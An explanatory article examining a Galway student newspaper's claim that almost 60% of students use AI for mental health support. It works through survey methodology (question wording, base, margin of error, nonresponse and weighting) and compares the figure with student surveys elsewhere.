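# The 2026 Galway student survey on using AI for mental health support

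## The survey, the newspaper and the university

In September 2026, Student Independent News (SIN), the student newspaper at the University of Galway in the west of Ireland, reported that almost 60% of the university's students turn to AI for mental health support. This report has no information on how many students responded, how they were recruited or how the question was worded.

The university has over 20,000 students, so if the 60% figure holds for all of them, about 12,000 people bring their worries, moods or symptoms to a computer program. But nearly every part of the reported sentence is ambiguous: who the 60% is a share of, which programs count as AI, what "turn to" covers, and which requests count as mental health support.

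A second Irish figure, published that month, is easy to confuse with the Galway one because the two are almost the same size. Kitson (2026), in *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice*, reported that 61% of people surveyed in Ireland had used AI in this way. That figure comes from the insurer Laya Healthcare and the AXA Mind Health Report. It covers people in Ireland generally, so it neither confirms nor repeats the Galway figure.

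### The newspaper

Student Independent News (SIN) is written by students, who can join by attending a weekly meeting. The University of Galway recommends it on its counselling service's web page as a way to get experience in journalism, photography and design. SIN's website carries campus, national and world news, opinion, arts, lifestyle and sport, and has an Irish-language section called Cainte. Its online archive goes back to the 2011–12 volume.

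One earlier article gives some idea of how the newspaper reports numbers about AI. Donovan (2026), in *298 suspected AI cheating cases at University of Galway*, started from a count the Irish Examiner published in December 2025 using Freedom of Information data. Irish universities had identified at least 416 cases of students suspected of using AI to gain an advantage in exams or assessments, 298 of them at Galway. Donovan took these figures to the university's academic integrity officer, Justin Tonra, who said that misuse of generative AI (software that produces new text or images on request) makes up a growing proportion of the misconduct cases reported there. Four students anonymously described being under suspicion. One had formatted a bibliography with the writing tool Grammarly, traced the citation problems to that, and got the essay accepted as a genuine effort. Seán de Búrca, then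 the students' union's vice-president for education, said students were unclear about what was allowed because the rules change from module to module.

Donovan handles the main number carefully. The headline keeps the word "suspected", and Donovan includes the Examiner's caveat that Galway was one of the only universities to collect specific data on cheating with AI, while some others do not record it separately. Galway accounts for about 72% of the known cases, but that share may reflect which universities kept count as much as how often their students cheat. Without the caveat, a reader would conclude that Galway's students cheat far more than anyone else's.

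The article gives less detail about surveys. Donovan cites a 2025 report from QQI, the Irish state agency for quality in further and higher education, in which 54% of "learner respondents" were unsure whether similar rules on generative AI applied across their modules, courses and subjects. The word "respondents" shows that the percentage is a share of those who answered, but Donovan does not say how many answered or how QQI found them. Leaving out these details is normal for a figure mentioned in passing, but they would be the first things to look for in a story about the survey itself. One article by one reporter is also weak evidence of a newspaper's habits.

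### Whom the 60% is a share of

De Búrca has since become president of the students' union and represents over 20,000 students, according to Galway Bay FM's *New University of Galway SU President takes office today*. HEA (2024), a case study of the university's student services from Ireland's Higher Education Authority, reports that they reached all students, "19,000+", in 2023–24. The difference hardly matters here, since 60% of 19,000 is still 11,400 people.

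These roughly 20,000 students are the survey's population, meaning everyone the result should describe. The sample is the group who actually answer, and it is usually much smaller. *Almost a fifth of Galway students living with family* (The Irish Times, 2025) describes a housing questionnaire that the students' union ran in 2025 on social media, in lecture halls and by email. It was completed by 1,710 students, or 8.5% of the university. About 12% of these respondents lived with family and 5% were in temporary or emergency accommodation. The newspaper added the two figures together and reported that almost a fifth of students at the university were in one of these situations.

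Strictly, the figure was almost a fifth of the 1,710 people who answered. Applying it to the whole university assumes that the other 18,400 or so students live in much the same way. The union's sample was self-selected, meaning it was made up of people who chose to answer an open invitation. A student who has spent September on a friend's sofa presumably has more reason to complete a form about housing than one with a settled room. Survey researchers call the resulting bias differential response, and the margin of error often reported with a poll does not account for it.

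The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, so it would be 8.5% if the invitation had reached every student. But nobody knows how many people scrolled past a link on social media, and it may be impossible to calculate a response rate for a survey that spreads this way.

If a survey on AI had the same turnout as the housing questionnaire, 60% of respondents would be only about 1,030 students. The result could still be right, but "12,000 students" would be an extrapolation from roughly a thousand.

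The percentage also depends on which respondents it is calculated from. Suppose 1,000 students answer, 800 of them use AI for any purpose, and 480 have asked it about their mental health. Then 48% of respondents have done so, as have 60% of AI users. Both percentages are correct, but a headline writer could describe either as a percentage "of students".

### Which programs count as AI

That last problem is probably smaller now, because so few students avoid AI altogether. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), the third in a yearly series from a British higher education think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK and found AI use "near universal". If 950 of the 1,000 students in the example used AI, 60% of users would be 57% of all students, so the choice of base would make little difference. HEPI surveyed only undergraduates in the UK, whereas the Galway figure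 covers a whole Irish university, including postgraduates. Still, it would be surprising if AI use were rare in Galway when it is so common in the UK.

Most of these students presumably use a general-purpose chatbot, a program built to converse on any subject, such as ChatGPT, the best known. It runs on a language model, which is software trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to make its replies useful. The user types or speaks, and the program composes an answer piece by piece, based on the conversation so far. The same program will draft a cover letter, explain a statistics exercise and reply to someone who cannot sleep the night before an exam. Its makers did not design it as a health service. It can write what a counsellor might say, but it has no duty of care towards the user, and ordinarily no clinician sees the exchange.

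A therapy chatbot may look much like ChatGPT on the screen, but its makers built it to deliver psychological support and tested it for that purpose. Some universities have tried such programs. Harvard's graduate school of arts and sciences describes a talk by the psychologist Peter Forkner, who directed the counselling centre at Bentley University in Massachusetts for a decade and oversaw one of the first university pilots of a generative AI chatbot for mental health. In such a pilot, the counselling centre at least knows that the program is in use and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. When a student opens ChatGPT on their own, the university is not involved and will most likely never know. Evidence that a therapy chatbot works is therefore weak evidence about what most students are doing, and a bad experience with ChatGPT does not show that therapy chatbots fail.

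Galway also has Cara, an AI-powered chatbot that responds to students' queries and fits neither description. The HEA case study lists it under the heading "Listen", among student-services initiatives that the university has aligned with the national framework for mental health and suicide prevention. It is debatable whether asking Cara how to book a counselling appointment counts as turning to AI for mental health support, and two students with identical experiences might well answer differently unless the question named the programs it meant.

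### What counts as turning to it for support

"Mental health support" covers an even wider range of uses. Researchers at the University of Bath, in England, surveyed students there. The university's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that students went to AI for advice when they were distressed and to understand their mental health. Some used it as a personal therapist or coach. The Irish Times' *‘It’s just there on your phone’* (2026) describes similarly varied uses outside universities. Some people use a chatbot as a stopgap when they cannot get care, while others who have been in therapy for a long time consult it between sessions or use it to reflect. The newspaper warns that using a chatbot can become something like a relationship for vulnerable people.

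Depending on how the question was worded, the 60% may count equally a student who once asked ChatGPT how stress differs from an anxiety disorder and one who confides in it every night and has told nobody else. The first has done little more than use a search engine, while the second is someone a counselling service would want to know about. A decision about staff or services would depend on how many students are like the second, which a counselling manager cannot work out from the combined percentage.

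The phrase "turn to" is also ambiguous about time. Its present tense suggests a habit, but newspapers write that way about all sorts of surveys, including ones that ask whether people have "ever" done something. The recall period in the University of Bath survey, meaning the time its question covered, was the previous six months. If the survey had asked whether students had ever used AI for this, the result would have been the same or higher, because it would also have included any student who tried a chatbot once in first year, found it useless and hadn't used one in the past six months.

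## How to check the 60% figure

How far to trust a survey percentage depends on what the question was, which group the percentage is a share of, how much of it could be due to chance, who chose to answer, and whether the results were weighted. It makes sense to check these in that order, because no statistical correction can fix a question that respondents understood in different ways.

The checks below need a number of respondents, so they use an invented example. Suppose 200 Galway students answered a survey and 116 of them (58%) said they turn to AI for mental health support. A newspaper could fairly call that "almost 60%". Anyone who gets the real numbers from SIN can run the same checks on them.

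### The question

Wording can make a big difference. *AI is changing how people seek mental health support* (Ueda-Ballmer, 2026) reports that about one in three young adults in a recent study had discussed their mental health problems with AI, but only about 6% of the young adults regularly spent hours doing so. A headline could truthfully have used either number. If Galway's users split in the same proportions, the 58% would include about 10% who use AI heavily, and the other 48% would mostly be occasional users.

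The purpose of AI use matters as much as the frequency. A quarter of respondents to the University of Bath survey had used AI for mental health support, but *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (Waterman, 2026) gives the share who saw the AI as a personal therapist or coach as 8.6%. A student who used AI to check the side effects of an antidepressant would answer yes to a question about looking up information, but not to one about emotional support.

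Asking whether students have "ever" used AI for mental health support produces a higher figure than asking about the past month. The "ever" figure for a given group of students also can't fall over time, because it still includes those who tried AI once and stopped. If SIN asked the same students again in a year, it could report an increase even if most of them no longer used AI this way.

The answer format can also affect the figure. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, warns that people tend to agree with a statement when they have no opinion or find it confusing. Asking students whether they agree with the statement "I turn to AI for mental health support" would probably produce a higher figure than asking what they did last month. A reader who has only the headline should assume the loosest wording (any use, for any purpose, at any time), because it is the most likely to produce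 a high number.

### The base

Online questionnaires often skip people past questions that do not apply to them. A student who ticks "I never use AI" may never see the question about mental health, and the software then calculates the percentage from those who did see it. If 58% of AI users said yes and 85% of students use AI, the share of all students is

0.58 × 0.85 = 0.49, or 49%.

The 85% is an assumption, and the result depends on it. The Irish Examiner's *Two-thirds of students have used AI services like ChatGPT, CSO finds* reports that 66% of students had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to 2025 data from Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Using that figure would reduce the 58% to 38%. Using the near-universal rate that HEPI found among UK undergraduates would hardly change the 58%. Use in Ireland has probably grown since 2025, so 38% looks like the low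 end.

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. The headline is accurate, but without the words "of users" it would be a claim about everyone.

The 48.7% in Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* is a share of an even narrower group, people who both use AI and report mental health challenges. If SIN's figure were also a share of such people, and they made up 40% of Galway's students, then 58% of them would be 23% of all students. The survey would have no data on the 60% of students outside that group.

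The quickest way to check whether the percentage covers everyone who took part is to look for the number of people under the chart or table. If 200 students took part but the mental health chart has "n = 170" beneath it, the 58% is about 99 people, or about half of those who took part.

### Chance

Even a perfectly drawn sample misses the true figure by a little, because a different 200 students would have given a slightly different percentage. The margin of error measures this chance variation, and calculating it takes only a few steps.

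Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If the true share of yeses is p, the average answer is p. The variance of a single answer, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). When n students answer independently, the variance of their average is p(1−p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. For samples of this size the results of repeated surveys would form something close to a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Hence

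margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n).

For the example, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.068, or about ±7 points, so the range is 51% to 65%. With 1,710 respondents, the number who completed the students' union's housing questionnaire, the margin would be about ±2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

The margin of error calculation is valid only if chance alone decided which students answered. Some random samples include a few too many AI users and others a few too few, so the errors average out. When students volunteer after seeing a link, a second sample collected the same way will probably lean in the same direction as the first. The formula gives ±7 points in both cases because it uses only p and n. Reporting a margin of error for an open online survey therefore makes the survey look more precise than it is.

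A bigger sample doesn't fix bias either. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a poll of the 2024 US presidential election with about 60,000 respondents, whom the pollsters had matched to the population's make-up. In Pennsylvania, 2,503 people answered. By the paper's calculation, the poll would have needed at least 130,000 respondents there to match the accuracy of a truly random sample of 1,000.

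### Who answered

Differential response is probably the largest threat to a figure like Galway's. Readers can calculate how large it would have to be to matter.

Odds are the easiest way to do it. In the example there are 58 yeses for every 42 noes, which gives odds of 58/42 = 1.38. Now suppose users are k times as likely to respond as non-users. The sample then has k times as many users for each non-user as the university does, so the observed odds are k times the true odds. Dividing by k undoes this:

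true odds = observed odds / k, and true share = true odds / (1 + true odds).

| k (users' response rate ÷ non-users') | True odds | True share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.76 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 26% |

The people running the survey would not notice even a k of 4. With 200 answers from 20,000 students, it would mean that 2.3% of users and 0.6% of non-users responded.

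The best evidence on the likely size of k comes from Norway, where researchers can link survey invitations to health records and so learn about people who never replied. *Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey* (Knudsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2026) followed 16,599 people invited to an interview about mental disorders. Among participants, 20.8% had been outpatients of specialist mental health services, compared with 16.9% of nonparticipants. By the paper's counts, current or former outpatients were about 1.2 times as likely to take part as everyone else. A k of 1.2 would lower Galway's 58% only to 54%.

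These were adults aged up to 68 who had all taken part in an earlier health survey, so the number does not apply directly to students. It is also uncertain whether people with mental health problems are more or less likely to respond. In that earlier survey, people who had sought care for their mental health were less likely to take part. Knudsen and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which psychiatric diagnoses were more than twice as common among non-participants as among participants. *A review of excluded groups and non-response in population-based mental health surveys* likewise found no consistent relationship between mental health and responding. Knudsen and colleagues suggest that poor health keeps people out of general surveys, while an interest in the subject draws them into surveys about mental health. If so, who answered SIN's survey may depend heavily on what its invitation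 said.

Distress alone probably could not produce a k of 3 or 4. Mass General Brigham's *Study finds highly distressed students use AI for mental health* reports that students with severe depression or anxiety were about twice as likely to use AI for mental health support. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that 30% of students are distressed, and that 60% of them use AI for support, compared with 30% of other students. If distressed students are also twice as likely to answer the survey, it would find that 44% of students are users when the true share is 39%, which gives a k of only about 1.2. For k to be much larger, the topic of AI would have to attract users to the survey, as it might if the invitation read "Do you talk to ChatGPT about your feelings?"

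The value of k could also be below 1. *Student Gambling, Substance Use & Mental Health* (Murray, Hughes and Monahan, 2026) reports that 30.5% of 904 students surveyed by AMLÉ (Aontas na Mac Léinn in Éirinn, Ireland's national students' union) would be embarrassed to get help for their mental health. Some of those students might be just as embarrassed by a questionnaire. At Galway, the suspicions of cheating that Donovan reported could also put users off answering a survey about AI.

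Other users may answer the survey but deny using AI. If one user in ten ticked "no", an observed 58% would correspond to a true 64%. There is decent evidence that students hide AI use, though it mostly concerns coursework. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI but estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the respondents and their peers are the same population, the two numbers should be close. In a second survey, students explained the gap mainly by shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points to another explanation, that students overestimate their peers' use, as they often have with heavy drinking. Both explanations could be true, so the 90% is not a reliable estimate of actual use.

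*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment on Vietnamese undergraduates, which avoids relying on students' guesses about their peers. One random group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. A second group does the same with a list that also includes the sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to, without any individual having to admit to it. The estimated rate of cheating with AI was almost three times the rate found by asking directly.

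It is unclear whether students are as reluctant to admit confiding in a chatbot as they are to admit cheating with one. They might well find it easier to admit talking to one about exam stress, since that breaks no rule.

An open survey can also collect answers from people who are not students. Pollsters call a self-selected sample "opt-in", and some people opt in only for a reward and tick whatever gets them to the end. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% of the 11,114 respondents in a Pew opt-in poll claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such trap questions. People claiming to be aged 18 to 29 were especially likely to say yes, and Mercer thinks many of them were lying about their age.

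Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes", which would raise the Galway figure. If they made up 18% of the 200 and all said yes, only 80 of the remaining 164 would be genuine users, or 49%. In a starker case, 20% of Americans under 30 in a December 2023 opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel a month later, 3% agreed.

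Bogus answers distort estimates of rare things most. Using AI for support is far more common than Holocaust denial, so an error as large as the one for Holocaust denial is unlikely here. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* adds that opt-in polls sometimes match random ones on the opinions of adults in general, but have gone wrong on young adults. NORC's *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* warns that fraud can reach up to 90%, the top of its range, in surveys recruited through social media. NORC is a US research organisation that runs random-sample surveys itself. The risk of fraud in the Galway survey depends on whether there was a prize and whether the link worked without a university login. A fraudster has little to gain from a student newspaper's unpaid survey.

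### Weighting

Surveys of students often attract more women than men. An earlier survey at the university, then called NUI Galway, collected 3,977 responses during the pandemic. The Irish Examiner's *Survey reveals impact of Covid-19 on college students* reports that 70% of the respondents were female. Pollsters deal with this by weighting, or counting some answers more than others so that the sample resembles the population.

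Suppose the 200 respondents in the example are 70% women, of whom 65% said yes, and 30% men, of whom 42% did. Together they give

0.70 × 65% + 0.30 × 42% = 58%.

If the university is really 55% women and 45% men, each woman's answer should count 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 times and each man's 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 times. The result becomes

0.55 × 65% + 0.45 × 42% = 55%.

SIN's respondents were mostly women, but this is a fairly small flaw because even a badly lopsided sample moves the figure by only three points.

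A survey described as "weighted to be representative" can still be biased by differential response. Weighting by sex changes how much women's answers count relative to men's, but it doesn't change the 65% for women or the 42% for men. If women who use AI were twice as likely to answer as women who do not, the 65% would be too high, and multiplying every woman's answer by 0.79 would not correct it, because that reduces the yeses and noes in the same proportion. With k = 2 in both sexes, the true shares would be 48% of women and 27% of men, or 38% of the university. Weighting by sex would only have lowered the survey's figure from 58% to 55%.

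*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), a paper on drawing conclusions from volunteer samples, assumes that taking part is unrelated to the answer once the characteristics used in the weighting are known. For Galway, that would mean that among women, users and non-users were equally likely to respond, and the same among men. The survey data cannot show whether this is true. According to *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), a correction needs information about the population from outside the sample.

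Langer Research (2026), a US polling firm, cites eight studies to support its conclusion that adjusting opt-in surveys does not consistently make them more accurate. In the Norwegian study, the gap in participation between outpatients and everyone else grew rather than shrank when Knudsen and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, marital status, income and education.

It would be better to weight by a characteristic closely tied to distress. The university knows how many students its counselling service saw last year, and a survey could ask respondents whether they were among them. If 20% said yes when the true share was 10%, that would be direct evidence that students with troubles were overrepresented, and the analyst could use the true share to reweight the responses.

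### A more reliable repeat

A check could start with the student register, the university's list of everyone enrolled. The registry could draw names at random and email each person a single-use link. Nobody could then volunteer, answer twice or answer from outside the university, and neither SIN nor the union would need to see the names.

The required number of answers comes from turning the margin-of-error formula around. For a margin e,

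n₀ = 1.96² × p(1−p) / e².

Since p is unknown before the survey, the safe choice is 0.5, where p(1−p) is largest. For ±5 points this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384. A university is a finite population, and each answer leaves slightly fewer students to be uncertain about, so a correction for its size N brings the number down a little:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N) = 384 / (1 + 383/20,000) = 377.

The sample is large enough to estimate the headline figure but small for more detailed findings. If 6% of students were heavy users, for example, the sample would contain about 23 of them.

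The 377 are completed answers, and most people ignore survey invitations. *Towards a health promoting university*, an account of an Australian student survey, gives about 12% as the typical response rate for university student surveys. The Bath survey got 9.1%. At 12%, the registry would have to invite about 3,100 students. The Australian team designed its survey with students, made sure that university staff could not see the answers, and reached 28%. At that rate, 1,350 invitations would be enough.

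The formula gives both versions the same margin of error, but the second is much better protected against users and non-users responding at different rates. To turn a true 26% into an observed 58% with 1,350 invitations, 63% of users would have to answer but only 16% of non-users. That is much harder to believe than the 2.3% and 0.6% needed in the first version. Money and effort should therefore go into persuading the students already drawn to answer, with two or three reminders, before inviting more.

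AMLÉ's 2025 survey gives some idea of how to recruit students in Ireland. In a case study published by the HEA, AMLÉ reported that recruiting was hard because students face so many surveys. It used its mental health podcast and newsletter, social media, email and campus visits. Collecting answers in person and sending a push notification from an app that AMLÉ uses with students worked best. Students also seemed more willing to take part once they heard that the results would lead to action. AMLÉ held back from advertising its incentive because the survey was partly about gambling.

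Copying these methods unchanged would undo the random selection, because a stall catches whoever is on campus and a mental health newsletter reaches people already interested in mental health. But most of them would work as reminders. The app could notify only the selected students, and a researcher could phone those who had not replied or offer to meet them. *Comparison of response patterns in different survey designs* notes earlier research in which offering more than one way to answer increased participation. An announcement in the university's weekly e-zine could confirm that the survey is genuine and explain what the union will do with the results, without including a link. A small voucher for everyone who answers would be simpler than a prize draw, and the Norwegian researchers gave each participant a gift card worth about 30 dollars.

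The invitation should describe a survey of student life and wellbeing, with AI as one of several topics. *Mental health-related knowledge, attitudes and behaviours in a cross-sectional sample*, from another Australian survey, suggests that a broad focus like this reduces the survey's particular appeal to students with a personal interest in mental health. The information sheet should still mention the sensitive questions, since students have to know what they are agreeing to.

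The core of the questionnaire could be short:

1. In the past month, have you used an AI program such as ChatGPT for any purpose?
2. In the past month, have you used one to look up a symptom, diagnosis or treatment?
3. To get advice about stress, sleep or low mood?
4. To talk about your feelings when you were upset?
5. For each yes: on about how many days, and which program did you use?

Whoever publishes the results should report every percentage as a share of all respondents, counting those who never use AI as "no" answers. The university could use its existing Galway100 focus groups, which the HEA has documented, to test whether students understand the questions the same way.

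Students should answer alone on a screen. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) found that students would admit to cheating with AI in an anonymous survey, but only one of the 15 offered an interview accepted. Sending reminders requires knowing who has replied, so the registry should keep that list and the researchers should keep the answers, with nothing to connect the two. A list experiment would offer more protection, but with 377 people split into two groups, its margin of error would be around ±20 points.

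Even this design would leave some doubt. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that a random sample is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both random and non-random surveys, but low response rates give their argument some support. The random panel used for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has a stated margin of ±1.6 points and a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone lost since the original recruitment.

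Drawing a random sample from a register, unlike sharing an open link, leaves a list of the people who did not answer. The registry can compare their sex, year and course with those of the respondents. Analysts can also compare early replies with late ones, on the theory that people who need three reminders resemble those who never reply. *Analysis of College Students’ Personal Health Information Activities*, a survey at the University of Kentucky with a 9% response rate, compared the first and last 30% of respondents and found no significant differences. This is a weak test because the most reluctant students are still missing. A one-question follow-up to a small random sample of non-responders would test more directly whether they differ from respondents, if enough of them replied.

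Finally, some of the students who open the questionnaire will be distressed, so the researchers need a plan for supporting them before sending the first email. Every sensitive question needs a "prefer not to say" option, and every page should show the counselling service's contact details and an emergency number, so that students who stop halfway still see them. Free-text boxes are a particular risk because nobody can trace and help a student who writes about suicide in an anonymous survey. The researchers could leave these boxes out, or state beside them that no one reads the answers in real time and offer a separate form for students who want a counsellor to call. AMLÉ obtained ethics approval from Ulster University before its survey, and an ethics committee would expect to see these arrangements in writing.

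## What surveys of students in other countries found

Most surveys of students in other countries have found that between 18% and 40% use AI for mental health support. One Canadian survey found 66%, but it included only students who already used AI regularly. The most useful comparison for Galway is a survey at the University of Bath, which is about the same size. That survey invited every student and asked about AI use over a fixed period.

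### The University of Bath study

Jeffrey Lambert, a health psychologist at Bath, and colleagues published the study in *JMIR Mental Health* in November 2026. They received answers from 2,020 students, 9.1% of those invited according to the University of Bath, so they must have invited about 22,200 people. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports that 25.1% had used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the previous six months. RexMolón's *IA y salud mental*, an article on a Spanish science news site, gives the number of users as 503. That is 24.9% of 2,020, so the researchers probably calculated the percentage from the roughly 2,000 students who answered this question.

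Waterman reports that 8.6% of all respondents, about 174 people, saw AI as a personal therapist or coach. That is roughly a third of the users. If Galway's users split the same way, about a fifth of its students would be using AI as a therapist or coach. The other two-thirds of users are not necessarily light users, because someone who asks ChatGPT for advice every time they panic might never think of it as a therapist.

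Use was highest among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third of whom had turned to AI, but most users were probably not in that group. If a fifth of respondents had very low wellbeing and 35% of them used AI, they would make up 7% of all respondents, out of the 25% who used AI. A counselling manager who assumed that every AI user was in serious difficulty would then be wrong about nearly three in four of them.

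Students with a declared disability were also more likely to use AI for support, although the university's announcement does not give the size of the gap. UK universities count long-term mental health conditions as disabilities, so this finding may partly repeat the one about wellbeing.

The researchers caution that they studied only one university, whose students may not be representative of students across the UK. The low response rate is a bigger problem for the 25.1% figure. The margin of error from chance alone is about ±2 points, but by the same odds calculation used for Galway, the true share would be 14% if users were twice as likely as non-users to respond, and 40% if they were half as likely. Bath's response rate is very close to the 8.5% for the Galway students' union's housing questionnaire. The Bath survey's main advantage over one shared through an open link is that the researchers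 know how many people they invited.

### Other surveys in Britain, the United States and Australia

The research firm Cibyl runs a yearly survey of student mental health in the UK. *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026), an article on the higher education policy site Wonkhe, reports that 33% of the 4,637 students and recent graduates in the latest round use an AI tool to help manage their mental health. When asked where they had turned while struggling, only 18% named a chatbot.

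These two figures are probably the best available evidence of how much the results depend on the question asked. They come from the same survey in the same year, so differences in recruitment cannot explain why one is nearly twice the other. "Managing" mental health can include planning a difficult week or keeping a mood diary, which people do when they are well.

Cibyl also asked what people used AI for. Wonkhe gives 22% for finding clarity or working out the steps in a difficult situation, 19% for venting, 11% for coping strategies and 10% for having a responsive conversation partner. It presents these as shares of the people who use AI for their mental health, but they are more likely to be shares of all respondents. If every user had picked at least one purpose, the shares of users would add up to at least 100%. These four add up to 62%, and the other uses Wonkhe mentions, mood tracking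 and journalling, were smaller still. If the percentages are shares of all respondents, about two-thirds of users used AI to think a problem through and more than half used it to vent. The 10% who wanted a conversation partner would also be close to Bath's 8.6%, although the two surveys asked about slightly different things.

Inferring a trend from Cibyl's results is risky because the sample changed. The number of respondents fell from over 12,000 in 2024 to 6,685 in 2025 and 4,637 in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, graduates rose from 6% of the sample to 20%, full-time students fell from 86% to 64%, and people over 25 rose from about a quarter to nearly half. If older people use AI for support less than undergraduates do, the 33% is too low an estimate for a campus like Galway's.

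An American study by Cindy Liu and colleagues found a lower figure. It used data for the 2024–25 academic year from the Healthy Minds Study, a yearly web survey of US college students. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* reports that 18% of 675 students had used AI for mental health. The students came from only two institutions, which Fordham University describes as an art and design school and a large public university. The 18% is therefore not a national estimate, even though Healthy Minds is a national survey.

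Use was also roughly doubled among students with moderate depression or suicidality, as it was among those with severe depression or anxiety. Asian students had about twice the odds of using AI this way. Doubling the odds is a smaller increase than doubling the share, since it would raise 15% to 26% rather than 30%. The groups were also small, with about 120 users in the whole sample, so "roughly double" could easily be one and a half times or nearly three times.

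In Liu's study, one of the strongest predictors of using AI for mental health support was using it for other things, such as coursework or planning a trip. If students start asking a chatbot about their mental health because they already have it open for an essay, the share who do so should have risen since 2024–25 as AI became a routine part of studying. Such growth could explain some of the difference between 18% and Galway's figure.

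The US also has a nationally representative study of people aged 12 to 21, by researchers including Jonathan Cantor of the policy institute RAND. In PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, Cantor describes its subject as using AI for mental health advice when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous". Only about one in eight had done this, even though the wording includes ordinary bad moods.

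Most of that age range is too young for university. Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* reports that those aged 18 to 21 were about four times as likely to use AI for this as younger adolescents. If the sample had about the same number of people at each age, a little over a fifth of the 18- to 21-year-olds used it this way. There were only 147 of them, so the margin of error is at least ±7 points, and the researchers advise caution. Even the top of that range is about half of Galway's figure.

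ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* describes a newer survey that found a higher rate among young people than one in eight. That would fit with growing use, provided the two surveys asked similar questions of similar age groups. Of the users, 63.3% had not told anyone. If some also hid it from the researchers, the true rate of use is higher. A youth poll in New South Wales, Australia, found a rate of use of 29%, close to the British results.

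Two surveys of English teenagers produced very different results. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, found that 25% of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had used chatbots for mental health advice and support, according to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Eleven months later, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reported a study of adolescents in England in which the figure was nearly 3%. Teenagers did not give up chatbots in between, so the eightfold gap between these similar groups must come mostly from how the researchers asked, when they asked and whom they reached.

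### Two surveys with higher figures

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports a Belgian survey in which 73 of 181 first-year applied psychology students (40%) had some experience of using AI chatbots for their mental health. The researchers set no recall period, so a single conversation at any time counted.

Of the 73 students who had used AI for support, 50 said they did so rarely, 16 monthly, 7 weekly and none daily. This means that 40% of all 181 students had ever used it, 13% used it at least monthly and 4% used it weekly. Four in five users said their conversations lasted no more than 15 minutes. If Galway's 60% counts everyone who has ever used AI for support, and those students use it as often as the users in this survey, about 19% of Galway students would use it at least monthly and 6% weekly.

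Psychology students are presumably more interested in mental health than engineering students, and 63 of the 73 users were women. The students also received course credit worth one mark out of 20 in an exam, which probably brought in people with no interest in the topic. That is good for a survey, but the study was only for users, and if students had to qualify to earn the credit, some had a reason to say they were users.

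The survey at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver came closest to Galway's result. *ChatGPT for mental health support* (Daswani, Wong Koo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 259 of 392 students, or 66%, had used ChatGPT for mental health. The questionnaire published with the paper shows why the figure is so high.

To take part, students had to have used ChatGPT or another AI tool at least once a month in the past year, for any purpose. According to the questionnaire, people who had never used ChatGPT did not need to fill it out. It then asked students whether they had "ever" used such a program for mental health support, defined as help with managing stress, coping strategies, emotional wellbeing, self-care or guidance on mental health topics, including looking for information. By this definition, a student who once asked for tips on sleeping before an exam had used AI for mental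 health support.

If 80% of students at the university used AI monthly, the 66% would come to 53% of all students, not counting any less regular users who had also tried it. The invitation may also have raised the figure, because it named both ChatGPT and mental health. Respondents could enter a draw for a 25-dollar gift card. Of the 392 respondents, 236 (60%) had ever spoken to a mental health professional. That seems high for a whole student body and suggests that the survey attracted people with experience of mental health problems.

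The British Columbia survey therefore can't confirm that a majority of students elsewhere use AI for support. It does show that a student survey can reach 60% from honest answers, correctly counted, if it asks regular AI users a broad question with no time limit.

| Survey | Who answered | How they were recruited | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one English university | Invitation to all students; 9.1% answered | Generative AI for mental health support, past six months | 25.1% |
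| Liu and colleagues, reported by Mass General Brigham | 675 students at two US institutions | Yearly web survey on mental health | AI for mental health | 18% |
| Cibyl, reported by Wonkhe | 4,637 UK students and recent graduates | Yearly survey on student mental health | AI tool to help manage mental health; chatbot as a place they turned to when struggling | 33%; 18% |
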